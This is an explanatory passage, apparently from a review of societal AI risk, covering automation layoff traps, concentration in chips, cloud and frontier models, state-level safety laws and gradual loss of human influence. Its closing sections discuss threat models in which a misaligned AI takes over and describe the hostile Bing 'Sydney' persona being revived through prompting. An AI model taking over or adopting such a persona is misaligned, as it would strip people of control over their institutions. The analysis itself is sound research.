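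Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that firms cannot observe how much their rivals automate and cannot easily reverse the investment afterwards. Ten large companies could probably notice one another's mass layoffs, but among thousands of small ones, a single careless firm could end a pact to limit automation. Such pacts are therefore least likely to work in fragmented markets, where they are most needed.

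### Where the lost money goes

The claim that only a tax removes the excess automation depends on laid-off workers recovering less than their full pay, since in the model the excess disappears if they recover all of it. If they move to better-paid work, firms automate too slowly, because most of the workers' extra spending goes to each firm's rivals. New kinds of work have often replaced lost jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that displaced workers have typically suffered large and lasting income losses, and that over the past four decades new work has not always kept pace with automation.

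Falling wages could also slow automation. In the ten-firm example, firms would stop replacing workers if the cost of a worker fell from 50 to just below 47. But if AI did the task for 10, wages would have to fall to little more than 10, and workers would be poor even with a job.

In this example, the firms' owners would replace only a quarter of the lost sales even if they spent the whole saving of 5 on the product. A more serious omission is that the model ignores spending from the 45 that the firm pays for AI, which becomes income for the AI supplier, its staff and the companies that build its data centres. If these recipients spent half of it on the firms' product, as the workers did with their wages, 22.5 would come back and sales would not fall. If they spent a fifth, 9 would come back and the ten firms would together lose 6 instead of 15. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that a model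 with one industry understates the harm, because laid-off workers also buy less from other industries. But payments for AI also support other industries, so the model could either understate or overstate the harm.

Lower prices would let people buy more with less income. The paper acknowledges that because it measures money, it understates the benefit of more plentiful goods. In early 2026, the Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 French firms (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but they expected no significant fall in their selling prices.

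The largest gap is economic policy. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from the same externality but model a whole economy with a central bank. In their numerical example, automation raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital from 40 to 43 per cent, and owners spend less of their income than workers do. If the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output ends up about 7 per cent lower. If it keeps everyone employed, output ends up 10 per cent higher, and workers' consumption falls at first but later exceeds its old level.

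A fixed basic income does not rise when workers are laid off, but a central bank that aims for full employment can replace spending as it disappears. Fornaro and Wolf note that its ability to do this may be limited if early automation pushes up inflation, or if interest rates eventually reach zero and cannot fall further. They suggest employment subsidies or labour tax cuts to help the central bank. They call their numbers highly speculative and do not predict a slump, but in their model the layoff trap is much less certain when governments respond.

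### What the jobs data show

Mass unemployment has not arrived. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed the payroll records of 3.5 million to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which probably overstates growth somewhat.

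Young workers have fared worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The losses are concentrated in jobs where AI mostly does tasks in place of people, and they come mainly from employers hiring less, not from people leaving or losing jobs. The Bank of Canada describes a similar pattern since 2019, in which unemployed people have found it harder to get work in exposed occupations, but workers in those occupations have lost jobs about as often as workers elsewhere.

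It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller one. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms.

Canadian data give less reason to blame AI. In Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not a job was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30 than for those aged 30 to 49, but the study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, population changes and trade tensions with the United States. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for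 decline in youth hiring* reports a similar conclusion from a later Statistics Canada study. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) warns that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

The layoff model requires firms to lose sales when AI destroys jobs, so even clear proof of job losses would not confirm it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the distinctive pattern would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, and they accept that layoffs have not yet reached the necessary scale. Computer programming, one of the industries most exposed to AI, does not show this pattern so far. According to INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, the industry's employment has fallen over the past two years while its value added has been rising, in both France and the United States. The industry is an imperfect test of the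 model, because programmers were never a large share of their employers' customers.

Comparisons between firms are no better as evidence. A Banque de France (2026) analysis of the euro area found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more heavily tend to expect faster employment growth. But these firms may be growing at the expense of their rivals, and in the layoff model the harm falls on rivals.

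### Hospitals that stop halfway

Organisations can also adopt AI too timidly. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who can reject an AI system, use it only for convenience, or reorganise their work around it. Its main example is the AI scribe, which writes up consultations in Britain's National Health Service. A scribe saves a doctor time immediately, but to treat more patients, a clinic needs new appointment schedules, which work only if enough doctors and administrative staff change together.

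Suppose convenient use saves a doctor time worth 4 and takes effort worth 1, for a net gain of 3. Reorganising takes effort worth 5 and saves time worth only 2, so a doctor who does it alone loses 3. Once enough colleagues have joined, each doctor who reorganised also gains 10 because the clinic runs more smoothly, for a net gain of 7. The clinic ends up with either everyone reorganising or everyone staying with convenient use. Doctors copy colleagues who seem to be doing better, so if few reorganise at first, the whole clinic ends up with convenient use.

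Mistrust makes this harder to escape. A hospital may promise to share the gains and then keep them, and larger gains make this more tempting. Doctors who reorganise may also face disapproval from colleagues who have not. Ercole recommends contracts that fix each side's share in advance, and introducing the change to whole teams at once. His model explains how a clinic could get stuck, but he has not fitted it to data, so it can't be used to estimate how many do.

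Doctors bear the disruption of reorganising while much of the benefit goes to others, whereas a firm in the layoff model keeps the saving and passes on most of the harm. A tax on automation could therefore help in a fragmented industry but make matters worse in a clinic that already changes too little. Slow reorganisation may also delay layoffs, because a company that uses AI only for convenience cannot replace many of its staff. About two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31 per cent of those firms told the Banque de France that they had already seen productivity gains. The low share is consistent with half-hearted use, although many of these firms may have started only recently.

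### From lost income to catastrophe

In the layoff model, the harm is lost income. Workers and owners become poorer, but they can still vote, strike and change the law. For this to become an existential catastrophe, layoffs would have to spread across most of the economy, and for decades new jobs and public transfers would have to fall short of replacing the lost pay. Governments would also have to leave the problem alone until people could no longer correct it, perhaps because workers had lost their political leverage once nobody needed their labor.

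The original version of the trap gives some reason to expect a correction. If the government returned the automation tax revenue to the firms, every firm would earn more than it does in the race to automate, so owners and workers could support the same law. That coalition would be harder to build if AI became cheap and adaptable enough for owners to gain from replacing nearly everyone. Companies that sell AI would have a reason to oppose the tax in either case.

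## Market concentration in chips, cloud computing and frontier models

Whether AI companies could block a tax on automation depends partly on how few there are and how long they can stay ahead. Market power is a company's ability to charge well above its costs or keep rivals out. If the leading companies could use that power to make their lead permanent, they would complete the four-part dynamic. These companies have much more market power at some stages of the AI supply chain than at others.

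### From chips to applications

Most advanced AI runs on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies such as Nvidia design them, and contract manufacturers called foundries make them. Cloud companies install them in data centres and rent them to developers such as OpenAI. These developers train frontier models, which other companies build into applications.

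Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. A market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

| Stage | Largest company | Next two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5% | Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | about 5,300 |
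| AI accelerators, August 2026 | Nvidia about 90% | – | about 8,100 |
| Cloud services, third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29% | Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | about 1,450 |
| Cloud services, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26% | Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | about 1,350 |

The foundry shares are estimates by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The estimates cover chips for cars and phones as well as AI, so TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is probably higher.

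Nvidia's 90 per cent share is a press estimate from Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article about the company's competitors. It is unlikely to describe all the AI chips in use, because the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, much of it on chips Google designed. Still, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. AMD, its closest rival in this type of chip, had recently reported $6.7 billion.

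Cloud services are less concentrated, and the combined share of the three largest companies fell from 62 to 61 per cent in a year, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). But that market includes ordinary websites and data storage. Ownership of AI hardware has become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

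No developer of frontier models has a clear lead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figure for Google DeepMind could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the company may have used more than OpenAI. The five together probably used less than half of the world's supply.

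The evidence on applications is the thinnest. The investment site inter.capital cites surveys that put Anthropic's Claude at 42 to 54 per cent of companies' AI coding work and OpenAI at about 21 per cent, but the range for Claude is wide and coding is only one use of AI.

Profits suggest that chip designers hold most of the market power. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after direct production costs, at 74.8 per cent. The research firm PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's at about 44 per cent in the second quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

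### Anthropic and its suppliers

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its filings show how closely chips, cloud computing and frontier models are linked. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent. Both also rent chips to Anthropic, sell models that compete with Claude, and resell Claude for a fee. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of new stock, and that Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought smaller amounts.

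The shares these suppliers hold in Anthropic carry no votes. Under the structure set out in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven founders casts 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses the majority of the board.

A shareholding can weaken competition even if it carries no votes. Suppose a contract is worth 100 in profit and Google's Gemini loses it to Claude. Google's stake in Anthropic returns about 13 of the 100, whereas a loss to OpenAI would return nothing. So Google has slightly less reason to undercut Anthropic on price, but also slightly less reason to limit its supply of chips. Anthropic warns investors that cloud companies may put their own needs first and learn things that help their competing products.

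By 10 November Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. At that pace, the first year's payments would slightly exceed a year's revenue, and the total would equal more than 13 years of revenue. Revenue has been growing fast, so this comparison exaggerates the burden.

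Some of these obligations are less firm than others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total is conditional or can be terminated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

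### How a lead could last

The best-documented advantage of large developers is that they can bear fixed costs, which don't depend on how many people use a model. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2024 estimated that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million. Research now costs far more than any single training run of that period. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent around $17 billion on computing in 2025, about half of it on research and training, and the company has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Research spending of $8 billion comes to about $8 for each of OpenAI's roughly one billion users, while a developer with ten million users would have to recover $800 from each to fund the same research.

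This is strong evidence that small companies cannot compete at the frontier using the same methods. It doesn't show that today's leaders will stay ahead, because investors can finance a newcomer. SpaceXAI began as xAI in 2023 and was using more than half a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Use of a model can also improve it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a loop in which developers of popular models collect more data from users, improve the models with it, and attract more users. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds a related advantage in a theoretical model of mergers. If a developer merges with a company that deploys its model, the licence fee between them disappears, so the merged company invests more in adapting the model and starts the next period with more experience. But it may also commit itself to its own model when a newcomer's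 would have been easier to adapt. The evidence that usage decides who leads is weak. If it did, OpenAI's huge number of users should have given it the greatest advantage, yet Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of it in June, largely because Anthropic had concentrated on business customers early.

A more powerful loop would arise if AI did much of the work of improving AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as making this loop its core business plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals without it. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is twice as capable. If AI research speeds both developers up until capability doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable, although the gap is still six months.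 The leader might use those months to win most of the customers or computing power. Nobody has yet shown that automated research has made a lead last, so this mechanism is the most speculative, but it could also have the largest effect.

Long contracts have a more visible effect because they reserve chips and factory capacity that others might want. Nvidia's supply commitments recently rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, and its long relationship with TSMC secures it space on the most advanced production lines. But such a contract can be as much a risk as an advantage for a developer. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes debt on which the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. At 9 per cent, an unpaid debt doubles in about eight years. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue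 targets. If demand fell short of expectations, these terms would strengthen the suppliers at the developer's expense.

Customers may stay with a company because leaving is expensive. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a customer that has adapted its data, working methods, security checks and staff skills to one company's products may face substantial costs in moving. This is plausible, especially for cloud services, but the paper does not measure the costs. Rising spending by existing customers would not show that these costs keep them from leaving, since satisfied customers also spend more. PitchBook also considers it uncertain whether Anthropic's own figure for this spending growth would hold up if restated under standard accounting rules.

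Companies can also use their money to influence the law. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it, and the final law lowered that maximum to $1 million. The lobbying is well documented, but that doesn't prove it caused the reduction. The industry is also divided over regulation. OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have backed a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, while Anthropic has given $20 million to one that supports regulation.

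### Signs that leads do not last

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading developers can charge. The best of them come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best American models. Customers who dislike one supplier's terms therefore have an alternative for work that an older model can do well enough. China is also building its own chip supply chain. SMIC, its largest foundry, increased its revenue by 20 per cent in one quarter, and Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China in its latest forecast.

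Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, has also announced that it will buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing these models. If the deal goes through, Nvidia will own an important distribution channel for the models that compete with its largest customers' products.

Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This suggests strong competition to supply older abilities, but it is weaker evidence of competition among the newest models, for which customers may pay much more.

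Many customers avoid depending on one developer. In a 2025 Andreessen Horowitz survey of 100 chief information officers, 37 per cent said their companies used five or more models. Anthropic likewise rents computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. But *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that several models may run on the same company's cloud or chips. Having a choice of models therefore does not protect customers from depending on one cloud or chip supplier. Google and Amazon now sell their own accelerators to others, and about 150 start-ups are designing AI chips, which makes Nvidia's position less secure than its current share suggests. Nearly all these designers still need a foundry to make their chips, however, and TSMC is by far the largest.

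Antitrust action has had mixed results. Under its former chair Lina Khan, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into cloud companies' investments in AI developers, which produced a staff report but no lawsuit. In 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, but declined to break up the company. Regulators also face a trade-off, because in Gan's model of the AI race, more competing laboratories increase the chance of catastrophe. Limiting Nvidia's or TSMC's market power might be easier to reconcile with safety than splitting up developers, although cheaper chips could speed up the race.

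### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

When the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, critics suspected that the executives would benefit from the rules they wanted. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published by the research group fast.ai, argued that the greatest risks of technology have come from people who use it to gather power and wealth. It said that the industry's leaders were in the best position to do this, and that rules against future rogue AI "would further cement their power".

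Regulation can protect large companies because compliance is another fixed cost. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on it, while Anthropic, at its recent rate of revenue, would spend less than 0.01 per cent. Requiring a licence to train models could be worse for newcomers, since the government might refuse them one. This concern was reasonable in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.

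By contrast, California's later law, SB 53, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion) and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The revenue of companies under common control counts towards that total. The law has been in force since January 2026 and requires these developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

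Neither of these two laws requires a licence, and a start-up would escape their main duties until its revenue reached $500 million, an amount Anthropic now earns in less than three days. At that point, a cost of $5 million would be 1 per cent of the start-up's revenue. Judged by their direct costs, the laws therefore do more to protect newcomers than to keep them out.

The thresholds may even be too lenient toward newcomers. A laboratory with billions from investors but hardly any sales could train a dangerous model without California requiring a full safety plan, although it would still have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents. A threshold based on spending would cover such a laboratory, and the New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act set one at $100 million in computing costs for training.

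Future rules could still favour the largest companies. For example, if the White House Accord's standards became a condition of government contracts for companies of every size, a start-up would have to pay for auditors that its larger rivals already employ. Lazar and colleagues also objected more broadly that attention to rogue AI distracts from what people do with the technology. The thresholds don't address this objection. SB 53 sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, but otherwise neither law does much about who owns the chips or the models.

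### From market power to power over a state

A company can dominate a market and still have to obey the government. The aggregator Particle News reported in 2026 that American officials had called Anthropic a risk to the national supply chain and that the Pentagon had ended contracts with it. Anthropic, then worth about $965 billion, challenged this in court. By November investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. Evidently the Pentagon thought it could manage without one of the leading developers, and Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's contracts.

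This would change if a state could no longer replace its supplier. Suppose the tax office, the courts and the army all ran on one company's models, and the staff who once did the work had left. The company could resist a law by threatening to withdraw its service, or merely by warning that compliance would cause delays. A second supplier would remove the threat only if it did not depend on the same cloud or chips. Governments would also be in a weak position if they needed a company's own AI to inspect that company, or if so much of their citizens' savings were invested in AI companies that no politician dared to lower those companies' profits.

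Rivalry between AI companies offers some protection, since they want different laws and a government can play one against another. Shared investments and long contracts could bring their interests closer together without any plot or deliberate seizure of power.

Concentration can also increase the power of the state. A US president who gained control of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, would have 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Any government would find it harder to obtain that share if thousands of companies owned the chips.

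## Slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state

People could lose control of their societies without any company dominating a market or any government seizing new powers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen through many separate decisions to let AI do what people used to do. Each decision might make sense to the person who makes it, and each AI system might do what its user asks.

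### Why institutions serve people

A shopper in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. The shopper has money to spend because somebody wants the shopper's own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think most institutions serve people for similar reasons. Their argument has six steps:

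1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people become less able to steer them.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
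5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a failure in one spreads to the others.
6. If all three drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

Every large society so far has needed people, so that need is easy to overlook. In the economy, that need would shrink as companies replaced workers with AI and let it decide what to buy and where to invest. People would also have less reason to learn skills that AI might soon make worthless. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho gives the example of a coding program that used to beat half of human competitors and now beats 85 per cent. Students who hear this may choose another subject, so the program might beat 95 per cent of the next generation without improving.

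People might still get richer for a time. Suppose an economy produces 100 and households decide how to spend 70 of it. If output grows to 2,000 but households control only 5 per cent, they have 100, up from 70. Whoever or whatever controls the other 1,900 can outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if the bidding makes food or housing unaffordable.

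The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful idea could survive without human followers. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and the case shows only that machines can help keep a cultural pattern alive. There is less evidence for this part of the argument than for the part about the economy.

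States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can interpret a harsh rule leniently, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did these jobs, elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

### How the safeguards weaken one another

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that one area would correct a failure in another. The influence these areas have on each other can just as easily do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway lawmakers and public attitudes. Companies, governments and individuals also face incentives to adopt AI at the same time, so there may be no unaffected institution left to correct the others.

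A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. The payments would solve the economic problem only for as long as the government chose to continue them. Giving voters more power over the government would help, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to whatever shaped their opinions.

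### What would make the loss permanent

Many past governments have seized property, abolished rights and killed their own citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even these governments needed people, so their subjects kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The claim that the loss of human influence would be permanent therefore depends on the premise that AI can replace people in practically everything a state and an economy need, including policing, warfare and the upkeep of the AI itself.

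If AI replaced most people but not all, those it could not replace would still have leverage. A few thousand engineers who kept the power stations running could go on strike and force a government to make concessions. But they might bargain only for themselves, so their leverage would do little to protect everyone else.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that competition between countries helped create democracy, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built more productive economies and better armies. If AI ran the economy and fought the wars, competition would no longer reward those choices, and a country that insisted on human workers and officials might fall behind.

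History only partly supports the premise. Some tyrannies fell because the population stopped cooperating, and AI would remove this important way of ending bad governments. But others fell because they lost a war or split at the top, and an automated state could still do either.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* focuses on the incentives of the powerful. Companies and governments invest in people because it pays, and Drago and Laine expect them to stop once AI does the work more cheaply. The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Political scientists call a country that lives on income from such resources a rentier state.

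Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government spends 10 on schools, which raises workers' output by 40, and taxes that output at 30 per cent. It gets 12 back, so it has a financial incentive to fund the schools. If AI halves the value of the extra output, the government gets back only 6 and loses 4. An oil discovery makes a government less dependent on its taxpayers but has little effect on the value of a schooled worker. AI could reduce both that dependence and the worker's value, so it might be worse than oil in this respect.

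*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token, also compares AI with oil. It recommends passing the tax before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But the paper exaggerates the poverty of people in the Gulf monarchies. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Qatar receive free health care and schooling, and many have government jobs, but they cannot vote their rulers out. Their disempowerment is closer to relative than absolute.

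Researchers disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only when governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s and began keeping the profits. If they are right, the effect of AI on democracy may depend on whether its profits go to the state, to companies or to a wide range of shareholders.

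Some countries have escaped the resource curse. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it later set up a fund to save the revenue. Botswana discovered large diamond deposits the year after its independence in 1966 and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years, and the party left office peacefully. Sound institutions can evidently survive a windfall if they are in place beforehand, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But both states still needed teachers, soldiers and taxpayers, so their experience doesn't show what happens when a state needs very few people.

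### Why elites accepted democracy

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks why the rich and powerful ever agreed to share power. He presents his model without equations and builds on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their theory, European elites shared power because they feared revolution. But the threat from a crowd is temporary, and the crowd knows that elites can break their promises once it goes home. Giving people the vote makes those promises much harder to break.

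*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked threats of revolution. It also gives the example of German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he hoped to win over.

Carvalho adds that elites needed workers. Strikes and riots interrupted production, and factories ran better with healthy, educated staff. This example, again with invented numbers, combines the two reasons. An elite controls output of 100 and must offer the public at least as much as it could get by striking or revolting. If workers produce 80 of the 100, the elite would lose 80 in a strike, and the two sides settle by splitting that 80 equally. A revolt leaves the public with 60 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds half the time when the police and army are human,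 but only one time in twenty when they are machines.

| What the elite must offer | Human police and army | AI police and army |
|---|---|---|
| Workers produce 80 of the 100 | 40 | 40 |
| AI produces everything | 30 | 3 |

The public keeps most of its share if it loses only one kind of leverage, but almost none if it loses both. Carvalho expects AI to weaken both kinds. Elites would then have no material reason to support public schools, pensions or a basic income, and good reason to undo them. Democracy could collapse even if AI were cheap and no company had much market power, because anyone with enough capital could do without workers.

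Elites could also withdraw from the shared economy. A family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays staff and buys food, and the state taxes nearly every step. If the family converted the factory to make robots that cooked, cleaned and farmed for them, the state would have hardly any transactions left to tax.

Carvalho cites research on repression by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This is some of the best evidence that AI can weaken protest, although it comes from a state that was already authoritarian.

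The model does little to explain why an existing democracy would give up democratic rule. The vote was valuable because elites could not easily take it back, and the same difficulty should protect people for some time as AI spreads. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal treatment of AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and says that governments could redistribute the gains from automation. Elites also disagree among themselves, and a losing faction may seek popular support. Elites who needed workers did not always give them rights, since slave owners and feudal lords took the labour they needed by force.

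Carvalho describes his scenario as an unlikely worst case. To guard against it, he recommends competition policy to limit economic control, national AI systems for democracies outside the United States, and choosing some legislators by lot. Selection by lot would make it harder for the wealthy to decide who becomes a legislator, though the citizens chosen might know less than professional politicians.

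### When many harms combine

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions can keep running smoothly while they stop serving people, whereas other writers expect them to break down. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which one abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes accumulative risk as smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until a critical event brings it down. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, none of which has to be catastrophic alone.

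Bales (2025) makes a similar argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He explicitly assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will be slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent will have a limitless goal that could lead it to conquer the world. These assumptions rule out most of the standard takeover stories at the start, but Bales allows the crisis to overturn the assumptions later.

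He then claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. He also claims that these harms will interact, making them much worse together than the sum of their separate effects, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

Most of the interaction comes from damage to society's ability to respond. Inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the government. Repeated emergencies can exhaust it, as the peaks of Covid exhausted Britain's health service. Wealthy people with private hospitals and gated communities may not notice the harm or see little reason to act. Disinformation can prevent everyone else from agreeing on what the problem is.

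Bales sees three ways a slow loss of human influence could end in catastrophe. A few people or countries might gain extreme power. Competing AI systems might come to make society's main decisions while pursuing targets, such as economic growth, that only roughly match human welfare. A misaligned AI might also take over, which would be easier if society had already handed much of its power to machines.

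| Account | What builds up | Condition of the state | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replacement of people by AI | Efficient, but unresponsive to people | Permanent loss of influence |
| Kasirzadeh | Lesser harms of many kinds | Less and less resilient | A shock leads to collapse |
| Bales | Harms that make one another worse | Overloaded at first, possibly very powerful later | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control to AI systems, or an AI takeover |

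Bales deliberately focuses on cases that go badly, so his argument cannot show how likely those cases are. He accepts that harms can also offset one another. A dramatic accident, for example, might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* gives a name to the process in which a threat weakens a society's ability to deal with it. Its main example is a city that falls under the control of organised crime. Gangs intimidate witnesses and bribe the police, which makes the gangs more powerful and the next witness easier to frighten. A threat can damage a society's ability to understand the problem, act on it, or cooperate. The essay argues that the point of no return usually comes well before the worst damage.

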